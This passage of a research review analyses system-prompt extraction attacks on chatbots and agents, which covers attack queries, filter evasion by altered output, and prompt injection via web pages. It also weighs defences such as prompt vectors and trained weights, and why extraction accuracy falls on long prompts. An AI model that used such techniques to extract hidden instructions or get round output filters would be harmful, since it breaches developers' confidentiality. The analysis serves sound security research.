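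Zhang and colleagues write the attacker's result as LM(p, q), the model's answer to the secret prompt p and the query q. Someone who has only a finished answer y can paste it into the same model and ask for the prompt, but they will receive LM(y, q). The model can't repeat p, because p is no longer in its input. At best it can guess p from y, which is recovery from outputs even if the request is worded like an attack query.

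### Why the assumption holds for a chatbot

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) notes that a deployed model receives the system prompt before any user turn. Anyone who can send the model a message can therefore put a query in the same input window as the system prompt.

When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they used the secret prompt as the system message and the attack query as the first user message. In all their tests, they put the query at the end of the input, where most products put the user's text. They expect extraction to be harder when a service inserts the user's text into the middle of its own instructions.

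The assumption also holds for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people configure with their own instructions. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a survey of 14,904 custom GPTs, 92.2% of which were vulnerable to system prompt extraction.

Text in the window can leak even when nobody asks for it. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which the system prompt came after a long series of jailbreaking examples from the user. The model often repeated the system prompt before answering, seemingly as a reminder of the goal. The paper's example comes from Gemma-3-27B.

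### Where it fails

| Setting | Does the attack query reach the prompt's window? | Is the prompt there as text? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a system prompt | Yes | Yes |
| The same chatbot with a filter on its answers | Yes | Yes |
| Finished text found elsewhere | No | Only while the model was writing |
| Last participant in distributed inference | No | Yes, in the user's window |
| Instructions that load when needed | Yes | Not until they load |
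| Instructions of a separate subagent | Only if the main agent passes the query on | Yes, in the subagent's window |
| Instructions supplied as vectors | Yes | No |
| Instructions trained into the weights | There is no prompt in the window | No |

The assumption fails most simply when a reader has only the finished text. Suppose someone asks a model to explain their sleep and exercise data and then posts the answer online. A reader can open a new conversation with the same model, but the original request won't be in that conversation's input window. If the answer came from a public product, the reader could still ask the product for its system prompt, but couldn't recover the other person's request this way.

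Adversarial queries also fail in distributed inference, but for a different reason. Ye and colleagues give the example of Petals, a system from Hugging Face and Yandex Research that runs large models on volunteers' spare graphics processors. The prompt is in the window while the last volunteer's machine handles the answer, but the machine's owner can't add a message to that conversation. The owner could submit a request as an ordinary user, but it would open a separate window without the prompt.

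This case assumes that the last participant follows the rules. The model reads each new token before it produces the next one, so if the last machine chooses the tokens, a dishonest owner could insert their own words and see how the model continued, though the user would probably notice the strange answer. Ye and colleagues consider an attacker who only observes, and the attack they tested uses only the text. Such an attacker may also see the intermediate results that other machines pass on, which could reveal more than the answer does.

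The assumption holds only partly for coding agents. Claude Code keeps some instructions in separate files, which an attacker can't extract at the start of a session. Once a task makes the agent open one of these files, its text is in the input window and can be extracted like any other text there. The attacker therefore needs to know or guess which tasks load which instructions. A prompt extracted at the start of a session can be completely accurate and still lack most of the rules the agent follows later.

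A subagent has its own input window, which contains its prompt and a task written by the main agent. The user talks to the main agent, which receives the subagent's report but not necessarily its instructions. This gives the subagent's prompt some protection, but the main agent can relay a user's request to the subagent. The separation evidently didn't protect Claude Code's file explorer, since Zheng and colleagues recovered a close match to its prompt.

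### A filter doesn't remove the prompt

A service can also leave the prompt in the window and block answers that contain it. This may look the same to an attacker, who asks for the prompt and gets nothing either way, but the model can still output the prompt in another form.

Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that returned an empty answer whenever the model's answer shared five consecutive tokens with the prompt. The filter reduced the success rate of their ordinary queries to 0% for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model. They then asked for the prompt in an altered form that they could convert back. Despite the filter, these queries recovered, at least approximately, an average of 72% of prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B, but almost none from Alpaca-7B, which couldn't follow the instructions for altering the text.

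Rewording of this kind can get past a filter only when the model has the prompt in its input window, so it would not help someone who has only the finished text.

### Two papers in which asking failed

Zhang and colleagues recovered 87.0% of prompts from Llama-2-7B Chat. Two later papers tested requests for the prompt on the same model, with very poor results. Ye and colleagues tried twelve requests, the best of which had a BLEU score of 4.64 for system prompts. In *DORY*, even the most effective requests recovered "less than 7.3% of prompts" on average.

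The 7.3% figure in *DORY* seems to be mislabelled. The best BLEU-1 scores on Llama-2 were 7.15 for Alpaca, 11.06 for Self-Instruct and 3.42 for Arxiv Math, which average 7.21. The 7.3% is almost certainly an average score for word overlap, not a share of prompts, so it can't be compared directly with the 87.0%.

There is a bigger difference in what the model could read.

| | Zhang and colleagues | *DORY* | Ye and colleagues |
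|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the window | Hidden prompt and attack query | Output text and request | Output text and request |
| Requests | 105 | 10 listed | 12 |
| Which result counts | Best guess for each prompt | Best request for each collection | Best request on the test set |
| Measure | Share of prompts with at least 90% of tokens recovered | BLEU-1 | BLEU |
| Result on Llama-2-7B Chat | 87.0% | 7.21 on average | 4.64 for system prompts, 12.16 for user prompts |

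*DORY* describes its requests as integrated into the original output texts. Ye and colleagues list all twelve of their requests in an appendix, and each has a slot for the output. In eleven, the request follows the output. In the twelfth, which asks for a likely prompt, the output is inside the request. Ten of the twelve are nearly identical to the ten in *DORY*.

So for user prompts, the model received an answer, followed by a demand for a prompt that it couldn't see. Ye and colleagues don't specify whether the system prompt was also in the window when they tested system prompts. The scores suggest that it wasn't. Their two printed examples of system prompts are roughly 130 and 160 words long, or perhaps 180 and 210 tokens. If a 256-token reply contained a complete 180-token prompt, its BLEU score would be about 70. An average of 4.64 would then allow complete leaks in at most 7% of cases.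 (This assumes that their limit of 256 tokens for outputs also applied to these replies.)

### Could something else explain the gap?

In *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024) ran the 105 queries of Zhang and colleagues on Llama 3.1 with ordinary system prompts. On average, 20 of the 105 queries (19%) recovered the prompt at least approximately, so an attacker who sends all 105 and picks the best reply will do far better than one who relies on a single query. The best of twelve should also beat the single-query average of 19%. Having only twelve attempts therefore doesn't explain a near-total failure, particularly since Zhang and colleagues recovered most of their development prompts with only five queries.

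The wording of the requests is a more serious alternative explanation. Most of the twelve openly demand the prompt, and Llama-2-7B Chat rarely complied with open requests in the tests by Liang and colleagues. Refusals could therefore explain much of the gap for Llama-2. GPT-3.5 is a better test because it usually complied. Yet in *DORY*, requests for GPT-3.5 to reveal the prompt also did badly, scoring between 4 and 10 on BLEU-1 on Alpaca.

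Low BLEU scores can be misleading, however, because BLEU penalises extra text and approximate match doesn't. A model that writes long replies could leak every prompt and still score low on BLEU. Suppose a 200-token reply contains the whole of a 20-token prompt. It passes approximate match, since it has all of the prompt's tokens in order, but its BLEU-1 score is only 10 (20/200) and its BLEU score is about 9.

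METEOR can distinguish between these possibilities because it gives recall much more weight than precision. Apart from a small penalty for broken-up matches, its original formula is

METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P),

where P is precision and R is recall. For the 200-token reply, P = 0.1 and R = 1, so the score is about 53. In *DORY*, requests for GPT-3.5 to hand over the prompt scored between 6 and 11 on METEOR for Alpaca, and the best request on Llama-2 averaged about 14 on its best collection. Most of the replies can't have contained the prompt.

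The limit on length is also a poor explanation. Most of the Alpaca prompts have no more than 20 tokens, and the two printed system prompts would fit within 256. The system prompts are ordinary descriptions of a chatbot's role, about a paragraph long. Zhang and colleagues recovered 76.5% of very similar role descriptions from the same model.

The results for individual requests in *DORY* suggest that the prompt wasn't in the input window. One of the ten requests presents the output as text from a language model and asks for a prompt that could have led to it, without asking the model to repeat anything. On GPT-3.5, this request scored 24.48 on BLEU-1 for Alpaca, while the next best scored 9.67. For Self-Instruct, the scores were 27.92 and 16.81. If the prompt had been in the window, asking the model to copy it should have worked better than asking for a guess. On Llama-2, the request for a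 guess did no better than several others, but the GPT-3.5 results are what one would expect from a capable model that had only the output to work with.

The missing prompt is therefore the best explanation for most of the gap, though the number and wording of the requests probably add to it. A model that can't see the prompt will fail however compliant it is. *DORY* instead concludes from its results that models may not comply with requests that involve the security of an application.

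This also affects how to interpret the baseline in Ye and colleagues' paper. For user prompts, the comparison is fair, because their attacker has a single output and no access to the input window. For system prompts, their attacker is a user of the service and could have sent it the twelve requests directly. The low score of 4.64 shows that the requests work poorly for inverting outputs, but it isn't evidence about how well they work when sent to the service.

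### Replacing the text with vectors

A developer can deliberately make the assumption fail by giving the model its instructions in a form other than text. A model normally converts each token to a vector by looking it up in a table called the embedding layer. Pape and colleagues skip the table and supply vectors that correspond to no token. The prompt's place in the window then holds no text, but the vectors there still affect the answer.

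To find the vectors, the developer starts with random ones, s′, and adjusts them until the model behaves as it would under the original prompt s:

minimise over s′: Σ ℓ(s, s′, u), summed over the sample queries u in U.

Here ℓ measures how much the model's answer to u under s′ differs from its answer under s, both in the tokens and in the probabilities the model gives them. The developer needs a set of typical queries but no hand-written answers, because the model's answers under the original prompt serve as the reference.

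Pape and colleagues first tried this with ordinary tokens instead of free vectors, but the scrambled prompts revealed parts of the original. The scrambled version of an instruction to reply with a pirate accent contained the words "Speak pirate tone". When they penalised readable text, the scrambled prompts reproduced the original behaviour less well. Free vectors did better, and on one set of questions they worked about as well as the original prompt. Answers under the vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to answers under the original prompt, compared with 0.80 between two sets of answers under the original prompt. Answers without the instructions had a similarity of 0.73 to those under the original prompt.

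They then sent the 105 queries to Llama 3.1 running on the vectors, and none recovered the prompt. Even when they lowered the threshold from 90% of the prompt's tokens to 50%, the only hit was a false positive caused by the word "poetic".

One of their examples is particularly good evidence that copying depends on text. The model's standard template adds two lines of plain text with dates before the developer's instructions. In response to an attack query to repeat the conversation, the model returned the two date lines and then the full instructions. With the vectors in place, it answered in a pirate accent, returning the same two date lines and adding that there were no earlier sentences to repeat.

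The vectors succeed only if the answers stay the same, accent included, so anyone who infers a prompt from ordinary answers has as much evidence as before. Pape and colleagues didn't test this kind of recovery. Most of their 105 queries ask for repetition, and questions about how the model intends to behave might reveal more.

### Attacks on the vectors, and their costs

Pape and colleagues also considered an attacker who has both the model and the vectors. Replacing each vector with the nearest token produced mostly the random tokens the optimisation had started from, with an occasional word such as "summary". Searching for readable text with the same effect as the vectors worked better. For two prompts, it recovered the phrases "pirate accents" and "southern accent", surrounded by gibberish.

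They consider these fragments of limited use because the attacker can't tell which words are real. But the original style instruction was only "Reply with a pirate accent", so the phrase reveals nearly all of it, and the model's answers would confirm it. They are right that the attack is hard to carry out, because the vectors normally stay on the developer's server. Someone who stole the vectors could also run them on the same model without understanding them, although they wouldn't work on a different model.

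The main drawback for a developer is that the service must accept vectors as input. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can add this with small changes, but a developer who rents a model through an ordinary text interface can't. The developer also has to repeat the optimisation whenever the prompt or the model changes.

It is unclear whether the method would work for the long prompts in current products. The main tests used one-sentence styles combined with a short task description. The vectors also reproduced the behaviour of a real prompt leaked from a custom GPT well. Pape and colleagues describe this prompt as long and complex, but it has only about 70 words and describes a single persona.

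A prompt with thousands of words of conditional rules is harder to preserve, because the optimisation keeps only what affects the answers to the sample queries, and these experiments compared only the first 15 tokens of each answer. That is enough to establish a pirate accent, but it would probably miss an exception for songs published before 1929 unless the sample included questions about old songs and the exception affected the opening words of the answer. The developer could add more queries and compare longer answers, but this would take more computation, and the developer would have to know which rules to test.

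### System vectors and trained weights

Cao and colleagues (2025), in *You Can't Steal Nothing*, propose a related defence called system vectors. It encodes the instructions as vectors that act on the model's internal representations instead of taking the prompt's place in the input window. The window therefore contains no system prompt to copy. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* also recommends intervening inside the model when a leaked prompt would be a problem.

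Protecting the prompt this way may make it a weaker safeguard against jailbreaks. In that paper's tests against long series of jailbreaking examples, a plain-text system prompt was the most effective safeguard, but also the one that leaked. The paper's steering methods differ from system vectors, so these results don't establish how well system vectors would perform. Like the vectors of Pape and colleagues, system vectors require access to the model's internals and don't prevent anyone from trying to infer the instructions from the model's answers.

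The remaining option is to train the instructions into the model's weights. Pape and colleagues did this with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable weights to an existing model. They trained these weights on answers the model had given under the original prompt. This reproduced the original behaviour about as closely as the vectors did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82 for both on the questions mentioned above. The added weights took up about 328 times as much storage as the vectors, and the developer has to load them alongside the model or merge them into it.

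In this experiment, Pape and colleagues compared only how useful the two methods were. They didn't send the 105 queries to the trained models, so they didn't measure leaks. A model trained only on answers was never given the wording of the instructions, so an attacker shouldn't be able to extract any but the shortest prompts verbatim. The model might still be able to describe its behaviour. If the developer trained it on the instructions themselves, it could have memorised them, and an attack query might then recover the prompt from the weights even though the prompt isn't in the input window.

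## Why direct querying loses accuracy on long, structured prompts

Direct querying tends to recover less of a hidden prompt as the prompt gets longer and more complicated, even when the prompt is in the input window as ordinary text. This has several possible causes, each of which would produce a different kind of error in the extraction.

| Possible cause | What the extraction would look like |
|---|---|
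| Copying errors add up | Nearly complete, with scattered wrong or missing words |
| The answer reaches its maximum length | Accurate up to some point, then nothing |
| The model summarises instead of quoting | Most of the topics, little of the wording |
| Sections of the prompt resemble one another | Skipped or repeated sections, or text that runs on too long |
| The prompt has rules against disclosure | A refusal |
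| The interface hides most of the output | A short answer or an action, with little text |

An average score can't separate these causes. If half the extractions are perfect and the other half are refusals that score zero, the average recall is 50%. It is also 50% if the model stops halfway through every prompt. Extraction studies mostly report averages, so some of the best evidence comes from tests that ask a model to copy a text.

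### A decline over five levels of complexity

Li and colleagues tested the effect of prompt complexity in a pilot study. They gave GPT-4o their 150 system prompts and ran a single baseline attack from Liang and colleagues. All five fidelity measures fell gradually as the prompts became more complex.

However, at least two things changed at every step.

| Step | Length in tokens | What the prompts gain | Source |
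|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 to 2 | 100 to 250 | Format rules or tools | Synthetic |
| Level 2 to 3 | 250 to 500 | Both format rules and tools, plus logic | Synthetic |
| Level 3 to 4 | 500 to 600 | Safety rules, including decoy prompts | Synthetic |
| Level 4 to 5 | 600 to over 4,000 | Content that is often redundant or deeply nested | Synthetic to commercial |

The step from level 3 to level 4 comes closest to isolating one factor, because it adds safety rules and only about 100 tokens. The last step changes length, structure and source together, so a drop in accuracy there could come from any of them.

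Commercial prompts by other writers might be harder for GPT-4o to repeat than prompts it wrote itself, even at the same length. GPT-4o wrote the prompts for the first three levels, so the attack was asking it to repeat text in its own style. Liang and colleagues found that models leak a prompt more readily when its wording is familiar to them, as measured by perplexity (the exponential of the average uncertainty of its tokens).

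The levels are also small, averaging 30 prompts each out of 150. In the main experiment, the ROUGE-L scores of a simple attack had a standard deviation of 29.22. If the spread within each level is similar, the average for a level has a standard error of 29.22/√30 = 5.3 points, and the difference between two levels has a standard error of 7.5 points. Neighbouring levels would have to differ by about 15 points for the difference to be clearly more than chance. The steady decline over all five levels is therefore stronger evidence than the drop between any two neighbouring levels.

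The choice of prompts evidently has a large effect too. Li and colleagues report that a naive attack recovered 16.53% of the structural keywords in their main comparison, 13.44% when they tested a defence, and 0.96% when they tested the components of their own method. They don't explain the differences, but they presumably used different prompts each time.

### Short and long prompts below a thousand tokens

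Das and colleagues compared two sets of short prompts with a set of longer ones and concluded that short prompts are more vulnerable for every model and attack query they tried. They report success rates of about 99% on short prompts and 92% on long ones (93% in their table) for Llama-3, and 99% and 87% for GPT-4.

Their full results don't support such a general conclusion. Each cell below lists the percentage success rates of the step-by-step query, the query with examples and the sandwich query, in that order.

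| Model | Short job descriptions | Short GPT personas | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 99 / 92 / 95 | 98 / 92 / 67 | 93 / 68 / 84 |
| Falcon-3 | 93 / 87 / 95 | 85 / 82 / 84 | 76 / 54 / 74 |
| Gemma-2 | 85 / 76 / 88 | 83 / 68 / 82 | 88 / 79 / 89 |
| GPT-4 | 86 / 89 / 99 | 97 / 99 / 99 | 46 / 60 / 87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 / 55 / 45 | 30 / 41 / 29 | 80 / 65 / 63 |

The long prompts were the easiest to extract from Gemma-2 and GPT-4.1 with each of the three queries. On GPT-4.1, the step-by-step query also achieved very high average cosine similarity and ROUGE-L for both short and long prompts. On GPT-4, the sandwich query scored 12 points lower on the long prompts than on the personas, and the step-by-step query scored 51 points lower.

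These prompts are long only compared with the short ones, which have around 40 words. One of the printed examples, for a travel-planning assistant, has about 150 words and would fall between levels 1 and 2 on the scale of Li and colleagues.

Das and colleagues ran the three open-weight models, but not the two GPT models, with a repetition penalty of 1.1 or 1.2, which may have made exact copying harder. The penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. In Hugging Face's standard software, these include tokens in the input, so the model becomes less likely to reproduce the words it is meant to copy. A longer prompt has more words that the penalty could change, which may partly explain why longer prompts did worse on exact match for the open-weight models while similarity scores stayed high.

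Liang and colleagues tested a wider range of prompt lengths, from 16 to 1,024 tokens, but with only six prompts in each of six length intervals. As prompts got longer, the attack on Llama-2-7B recovered a smaller share of them completely but recovered at least one run of 12 tokens from a larger share, which approached 100% for prompts averaging 663 tokens.

The rise is partly a product of the measure, which counts the leak of any 12-token run as a success. A 16-token prompt contains five such runs, and a 663-token prompt contains 652. But Liang and colleagues also report that the total number of leaked tokens grew with prompt length. An attacker is therefore less likely to get all of a long prompt, but will probably get more text from it.

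### How accurately models copy long texts

The sentence-by-sentence calculation showed that a constant error rate makes complete copies of long prompts rarer but doesn't lower the average share of text recovered. A fall in that share must therefore have another cause.

Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observed such a loss of accuracy in a plain copying task. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, they gave 11 open-weight models lists of 28-digit numbers and told them to write Python code containing every number. They made 2,200 runs at each list length.

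| Numbers in the list | Perfect runs | Average share copied, all models | Average share copied, gpt-oss-120b | Most numbers copied by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 63% | 100% | 100 |
| 300 | 0% | 16% | 74% | 269 |
| 500 | 0% | 7% | 36% | 271 |

Long digit strings are unusually hard to copy because they lack the grammar and meaning that help a model recover from a doubtful word in ordinary prose. Copying errors may not be the only cause of the sharp drop in accuracy, however. In 45% of the runs with 300 numbers and 57% of those with 500, the output contained none of the numbers. A list of 500 takes at least 6,000 tokens, and software for running models locally often limits the input window to a few thousand unless the user changes the setting, so some of the models may never have received the whole list.

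Errors in more natural text are less dramatic but still common. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had models find and reproduce passages from contracts, scientific papers and code, as well as random strings resembling security keys. Ministral-8B copied 96% of the code snippets exactly, but only 41% of the passages from papers and 19% of the contract clauses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, copied 56% of the contract clauses. The contract task also requires the model to pick out the right clauses and put them in a structured format, so not all of the contract failures are copying errors.

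More useful for explaining the loss is where the errors occurred. At each position, the researchers calculated the source margin,

Δ = (score of the correct token) − (highest score of any other token),

where the scores are the numbers that the model converts into probabilities. Most correctly copied tokens had a large positive margin, and the errors clustered where the margin was close to zero. In one example, a model wrote "Ipv" for "IPv" in the middle of a random string. In another, it had to copy a laboratory procedure but stopped after the first sentence, apparently taking the full stop for the end of the passage.

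Copying errors therefore accumulate with the number of error-prone points in a text, not at a fixed rate per token. These points include unusual capitalisation, arbitrary identifiers and places where the passage could plausibly end. Long prompts have more of them, and a prompt full of tool names may have more than plain prose of the same length.

Training can remove many of the errors. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on such tasks raised its exact-match rate on contracts from 16% to 96%. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Under Repetition* that frontier models copy strings of random letters almost perfectly. Current models can evidently copy long texts, at least when the texts aren't repetitive.

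### Limits on the length of an answer

A service that limits answers to C tokens can return at most C/n of an n-token prompt in one reply. With the 512-token limit that Das and colleagues set, recall on a 4,000-token prompt couldn't exceed 12.8%. Even a perfect copy up to the limit would have a ROUGE-L F-score of about 23.

Haque and colleagues' results seem to reflect a limit of this kind. The best run of gpt-oss-120b contained 269 numbers when the list had 300, and 271 when it had 500. The best runs of the smaller gpt-oss-20b contained 265 and 259. At very roughly 15 tokens per line of code, 270 lines take about 4,000 tokens, close to the common limit of 4,096. The researchers also suspect a limit, but they had no record of output lengths to confirm it.

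Such a ceiling would explain only part of the loss. If gpt-oss-120b had always copied 270 numbers, its average would have been 90% on the lists of 300 and 54% on the lists of 500. The actual averages were 74% and 36%, so the model copied fewer than 270 numbers on average.

The output limit could have affected only the level 5 prompts of Li and colleagues. The first version of GPT-4o could write at most 4,096 tokens per answer, and later versions can write up to 16,384. An attacker can also get around a limit by asking for the prompt in sections. Output limits are therefore more likely to explain poor scores in experiments with low caps than failures against current products.

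### Repetitive and nested sections

The boilerplate that tool descriptions share could cause errors in a model that copies by matching. Such a model finds the last few words it wrote in the source and continues with whatever follows them. If those words occur in several places, it may continue from the wrong one.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* by asking GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made up of two symbols, with lengths from 128 to about 4,000. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%.

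They then varied repetition while keeping length fixed. They built each 1,000-symbol string by repeating a block of 4 to 10 symbols and changing some symbols at random. The fewer they changed, the more repetitive the string was. All three models did worse as repetition increased. This is better evidence about a cause than anything in the studies of prompt extraction, because only repetition varied.

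The researchers also looked inside small models they had trained to copy. These models copied partly by matching nearby text and partly by tracking positions. The tracking didn't extend reliably to strings longer than those in training, and repeated text caused matching errors. When the researchers numbered tokens by line and column, so that each symbol in the copy had the same column number as its source, small models could copy strings far longer than any they had trained on.

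*Copying Under Repetition* adds that frontier models often fail to stop at the right point when copying long runs of the same letter, writing far too much or too little. It proves that this is unavoidable for one class of transformers. These models get information about position only through an adjustment to attention that stops changing with distance. With limited numerical precision, the effect of each further identical token eventually rounds to zero, so the model makes the same prediction after 10,000 copies of a letter as after 10,001. The proof doesn't cover RoPE, the position method in most current models, but small RoPE models in the same study also failed on long strings of identical tokens.

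In July 2025, Chroma, a company that makes search tools for AI, reported in *Context Rot* that models including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 got worse at reproducing a series of repeated words as the series grew. Chroma presents its tasks as isolating the effect of length, but a longer series of repeated words is also more repetitive. Since frontier models copy random letters so well, repetition may account for much of the decline.

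It is less clear that repetition matters for real prompts. Liang and colleagues compared natural-language instructions with descriptions of software functions in JSON, a nested data format, using prompts of 256 to 1,024 tokens. The attack recovered some of the JSON descriptions completely at lengths where it recovered almost none of the natural-language prompts, although the researchers had expected the JSON to be harder because it contains web addresses and generated keys.

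Structure alone therefore doesn't seem to make a prompt harder to copy. Predictable field names and brackets may help by leaving fewer places where the model could choose a different wording. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers added a sentence introducing the function to the JSON prompts only. They also tested function descriptions separately, and each was at most about 1,000 tokens long. An agent's prompt that describes 40 similar tools gives the model many more chances to jump from one description to another, and nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

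### Summaries, refusals and format rules

Some models may be able to copy the prompt but summarise it instead. Haque and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and concise biases them against reproducing long, repetitive text, but they didn't measure this. Zheng and colleagues classified only 2% of their extractions as verbatim, though many of their targets may have had no hidden prompt to quote.

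With open requests, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 reached 100% on a measure of similarity for 79% of prompts, but reproduced a run of 12 tokens for only 3%. Liang and colleagues argue from this pattern that GPT-4 tends to rephrase its prompt, but rephrasing can't explain the gap, because a reworded prompt wouldn't reach 100% similarity. The similarity formula divides by the length of the shorter text, so short replies made up of words from the prompt may have reached 100%. The two measures are much closer together for Llama-2, which Liang and colleagues used to study length.

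In one result on agents, the recovered prompt looks more like a summary. Li and colleagues' attack reached a semantic similarity of 78 on the web agent SeeAct but recovered only 4% of its structural keywords. On MobileAgent, it reached a similarity of 82 and recovered 77% of the keywords. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to SeeAct's tool descriptions, which are exceptionally verbose, while the recovered text is compact. However, their attack uses a language model to assemble the reconstruction, so that model may have done the summarising instead of the agent.

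Refusals are easier to detect. Li and colleagues end an attack and count it as a failure if the service refuses. Their naive attack had an average BERTScore of 63.95 with a standard deviation of 36.67. That spread is enormous for BERTScore, which gives even a poor guess about 80. Suppose that a share a of the attempts scored v and the rest scored zero. Then

av = 63.95 and v√(a(1 − a)) = 36.67,

which gives a = 0.75 and v = 85. So about a quarter of the attempts probably ended in a refusal or an empty answer. But even if those attempts are left out, the average ROUGE-L rises only from 18 to 24. Most of the loss came from replies that the model did give.

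Rules in a prompt that forbid disclosing it make refusals more likely. When Li and colleagues added such a rule, the share of structural keywords that the naive attack recovered fell from 13.44% to 2.67%. Two attacks that infer the prompt from ordinary answers did no worse, as one would expect if the rule works by making the model refuse. Long commercial prompts are more likely to contain such rules than short personas, so in a study that didn't record the rules, their effect could look like an effect of length.

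The effect of these rules depends on the model. The safety instruction that stopped all three attacks on GPT-4.1 in the tests by Das and colleagues was much weaker on Gemma-2, where it reduced the success rate of the step-by-step query on long prompts only from 87.5% to 74.5%. (Their figures for this defence need some caution, because they are identical for all three attack queries in every row of the table.)

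A structured prompt can also cause direct querying to fail without any safety rule. If it requires every answer to follow a fixed form, the model may fill in the form instead of repeating the instructions, as the stock-control bot did. The model is then following the prompt's instructions about how to reply, rather than failing to copy a complicated text.

### When only the final answer or action is visible

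In a separate test, Li and colleagues had the model write its reasoning, a record of its tool calls and a final answer, then used a script to hide everything except the answer. The attack recovered less of the prompt, especially when measured by whole-text similarity.

This shows that hiding intermediate text can reduce leaks, but not why. The model might restate its instructions while reasoning and then give a short answer, in which case the script removes the leaked text. Or, if the attack adapts to the model's responses, the later queries might be worse because the attacker has less feedback. In either case, the final answer was still free text, so the model could have written out the whole prompt there. Scoring the reasoning, tool calls and answer separately would show where the prompt's text appeared.

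An interface that shows only actions is much more restrictive. If an agent can choose among 20 actions, each choice reveals at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per character. The core prompt of Claude Fable 5.1 has about 28,000 characters, so an attacker would need around 6,500 actions to recover a prompt that long word for word, even if every action revealed as much as possible.

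Most agents that operate a screen can also type, which gives the attacker a way around this limit. Li and colleagues placed attack queries on a web page and tried to get six agents to type their own prompts into a text field. The naive attack recovered none of the structural keywords from any agent, and its ROUGE-L scores ranged from 0.5 to 3.1. In the paper's example for AppAgent, which operates a phone, the agent typed back only the attacker's instruction.

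These scores are far worse than the chatbot's, but the agents differed from the chatbot in more than their interface. The query came from a web page instead of the user, and an agent may treat text on a page as something to read rather than as a request. The agents also had long prompts with strict rules about which actions to output. A fairer test would give the same agent the same query as a user message, once with its full text output visible and once with only its actions visible.

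### Length, structure or model?

Length clearly makes a complete and exact extraction less likely, as the arithmetic predicts and as Liang and colleagues observed on Llama-2. It is much less certain that length by itself reduces the share of a prompt that an attacker recovers. Das and colleagues found long prompts harder to extract from some models and easier from others. Li and colleagues found a decline over a much wider range of lengths, but their design can't show that length caused it.

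Outside prompt recovery, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* reports that models solve problems less well when the input is longer, even if the extra text is blank space. But having the model recite the relevant evidence first improved GPT-4o's results, which suggests that reciting a passage from a long input is easier for a model than reasoning about it.

The instructions in a structured prompt probably hinder extraction more than its formatting does. JSON did not hinder extraction from Llama-2, while rules about disclosure and output format can prevent extraction altogether. Heavy repetition may make copying harder, but the evidence comes from artificial strings that are far more repetitive than a system prompt.

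The choice of model affects accuracy at least as much as prompt length does, in the range where both have been measured. With the same query and short personas, the success rate was 97% for GPT-4 and 30% for GPT-4.1. The wording of the query matters almost as much. On the long prompts, changing from the step-by-step query to the sandwich raised GPT-4's rate from 46% to 87%. The five-level pilot used one model and one baseline attack, so accuracy might fall faster or slower with others.

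An experiment that changed one factor at a time could settle much of this. Researchers could write arbitrary rules that no model would guess and use them to build prompts of 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. Each longer prompt would begin with the full text of the one before it. They would write each prompt in both plain prose and nested JSON, with and without a rule against disclosure, for a total of 16 versions. Another set of JSON prompts with nearly identical tool descriptions would test the effect of repetition.

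The most important control would be to test the same text in two conditions. In one, it would be the hidden system prompt, and the researchers would send an attack query. In the other, they would paste it into an ordinary message and ask the model to copy it. The output limit would have to be well above the text's length. If accuracy fell with length in both conditions, the model would be having trouble copying. If it fell only for the hidden prompt, the model would be refusing, summarising or following the prompt's rules about how to answer, and the researchers could tell which by reading the extractions.

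## Why recovery from outputs loses accuracy on long, detailed prompts

Someone recovering a prompt from an ordinary answer can use only the parts of the prompt that affected that answer. As a prompt gains rules, each answer tends to reflect a smaller share of them. A model asked to copy its prompt doesn't have this limit, because the whole prompt is in its input window, though it may still copy it badly.

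### A prompt with ten rules

Suppose a bicycle workshop's chatbot has a hidden prompt with ten rules. A customer asks what a basic service costs, and the chatbot answers, "A basic service at our bicycle workshop costs €60 including tax. Would you like to book a visit?"

| Rule in the hidden prompt | Trace in the answer |
|---|---|
| Act as the assistant of a bicycle workshop | "our bicycle workshop" |
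| Give prices including tax | "including tax" |
| End by offering to book a visit | "book a visit" |
| Use at most two sentences | None that stands out, since many short answers have two sentences |
| Reply in the customer's language | None, since the model would do this anyway |
| Never promise a same-day repair | None |
| After a crash, advise a frame inspection | None |
| Take 10% off for students who ask | None |
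| Send warranty claims to the manager | None |
| Never discuss other workshops | None |

DORY would start with a draft based on this answer. It would then take hints from the low-uncertainty tokens of one key sentence, and use a second answer, generated from the draft, to identify noise.

The hints are tokens from the answer, so they can't include "crash", "student" or "warranty". Even when the bot follows a rule, the answer may contain none of the rule's words. For example, the two-sentence limit affects the length of the answer, but the answer doesn't mention it.

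The first sentence is probably the key one here, and it contains evidence for only two of the three visible rules. One sentence may be enough to recover a one-line instruction, such as a request for a Python function, but rules about prices, bookings and warranties affect different sentences, and often different conversations.

Suppose the draft contains the three visible rules but also calls the workshop "friendly", which the real prompt doesn't. If the second answer confidently repeats "friendly", the noise step can catch the mistake. The corrected guess then has three correct rules and no invented detail, but it still lacks the other seven because removing errors doesn't add missing rules.

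The noise step may even count against a correct rule, as it could with "toothpaste" in the jingle example. The second answer will probably offer to book a visit, but "book" wasn't in the key sentence, so it isn't a hint and DORY can treat it as noise. The more rules a prompt has, the more of the real evidence lies outside the key sentence, where DORY can make this mistake.

### What DORY's results show about length

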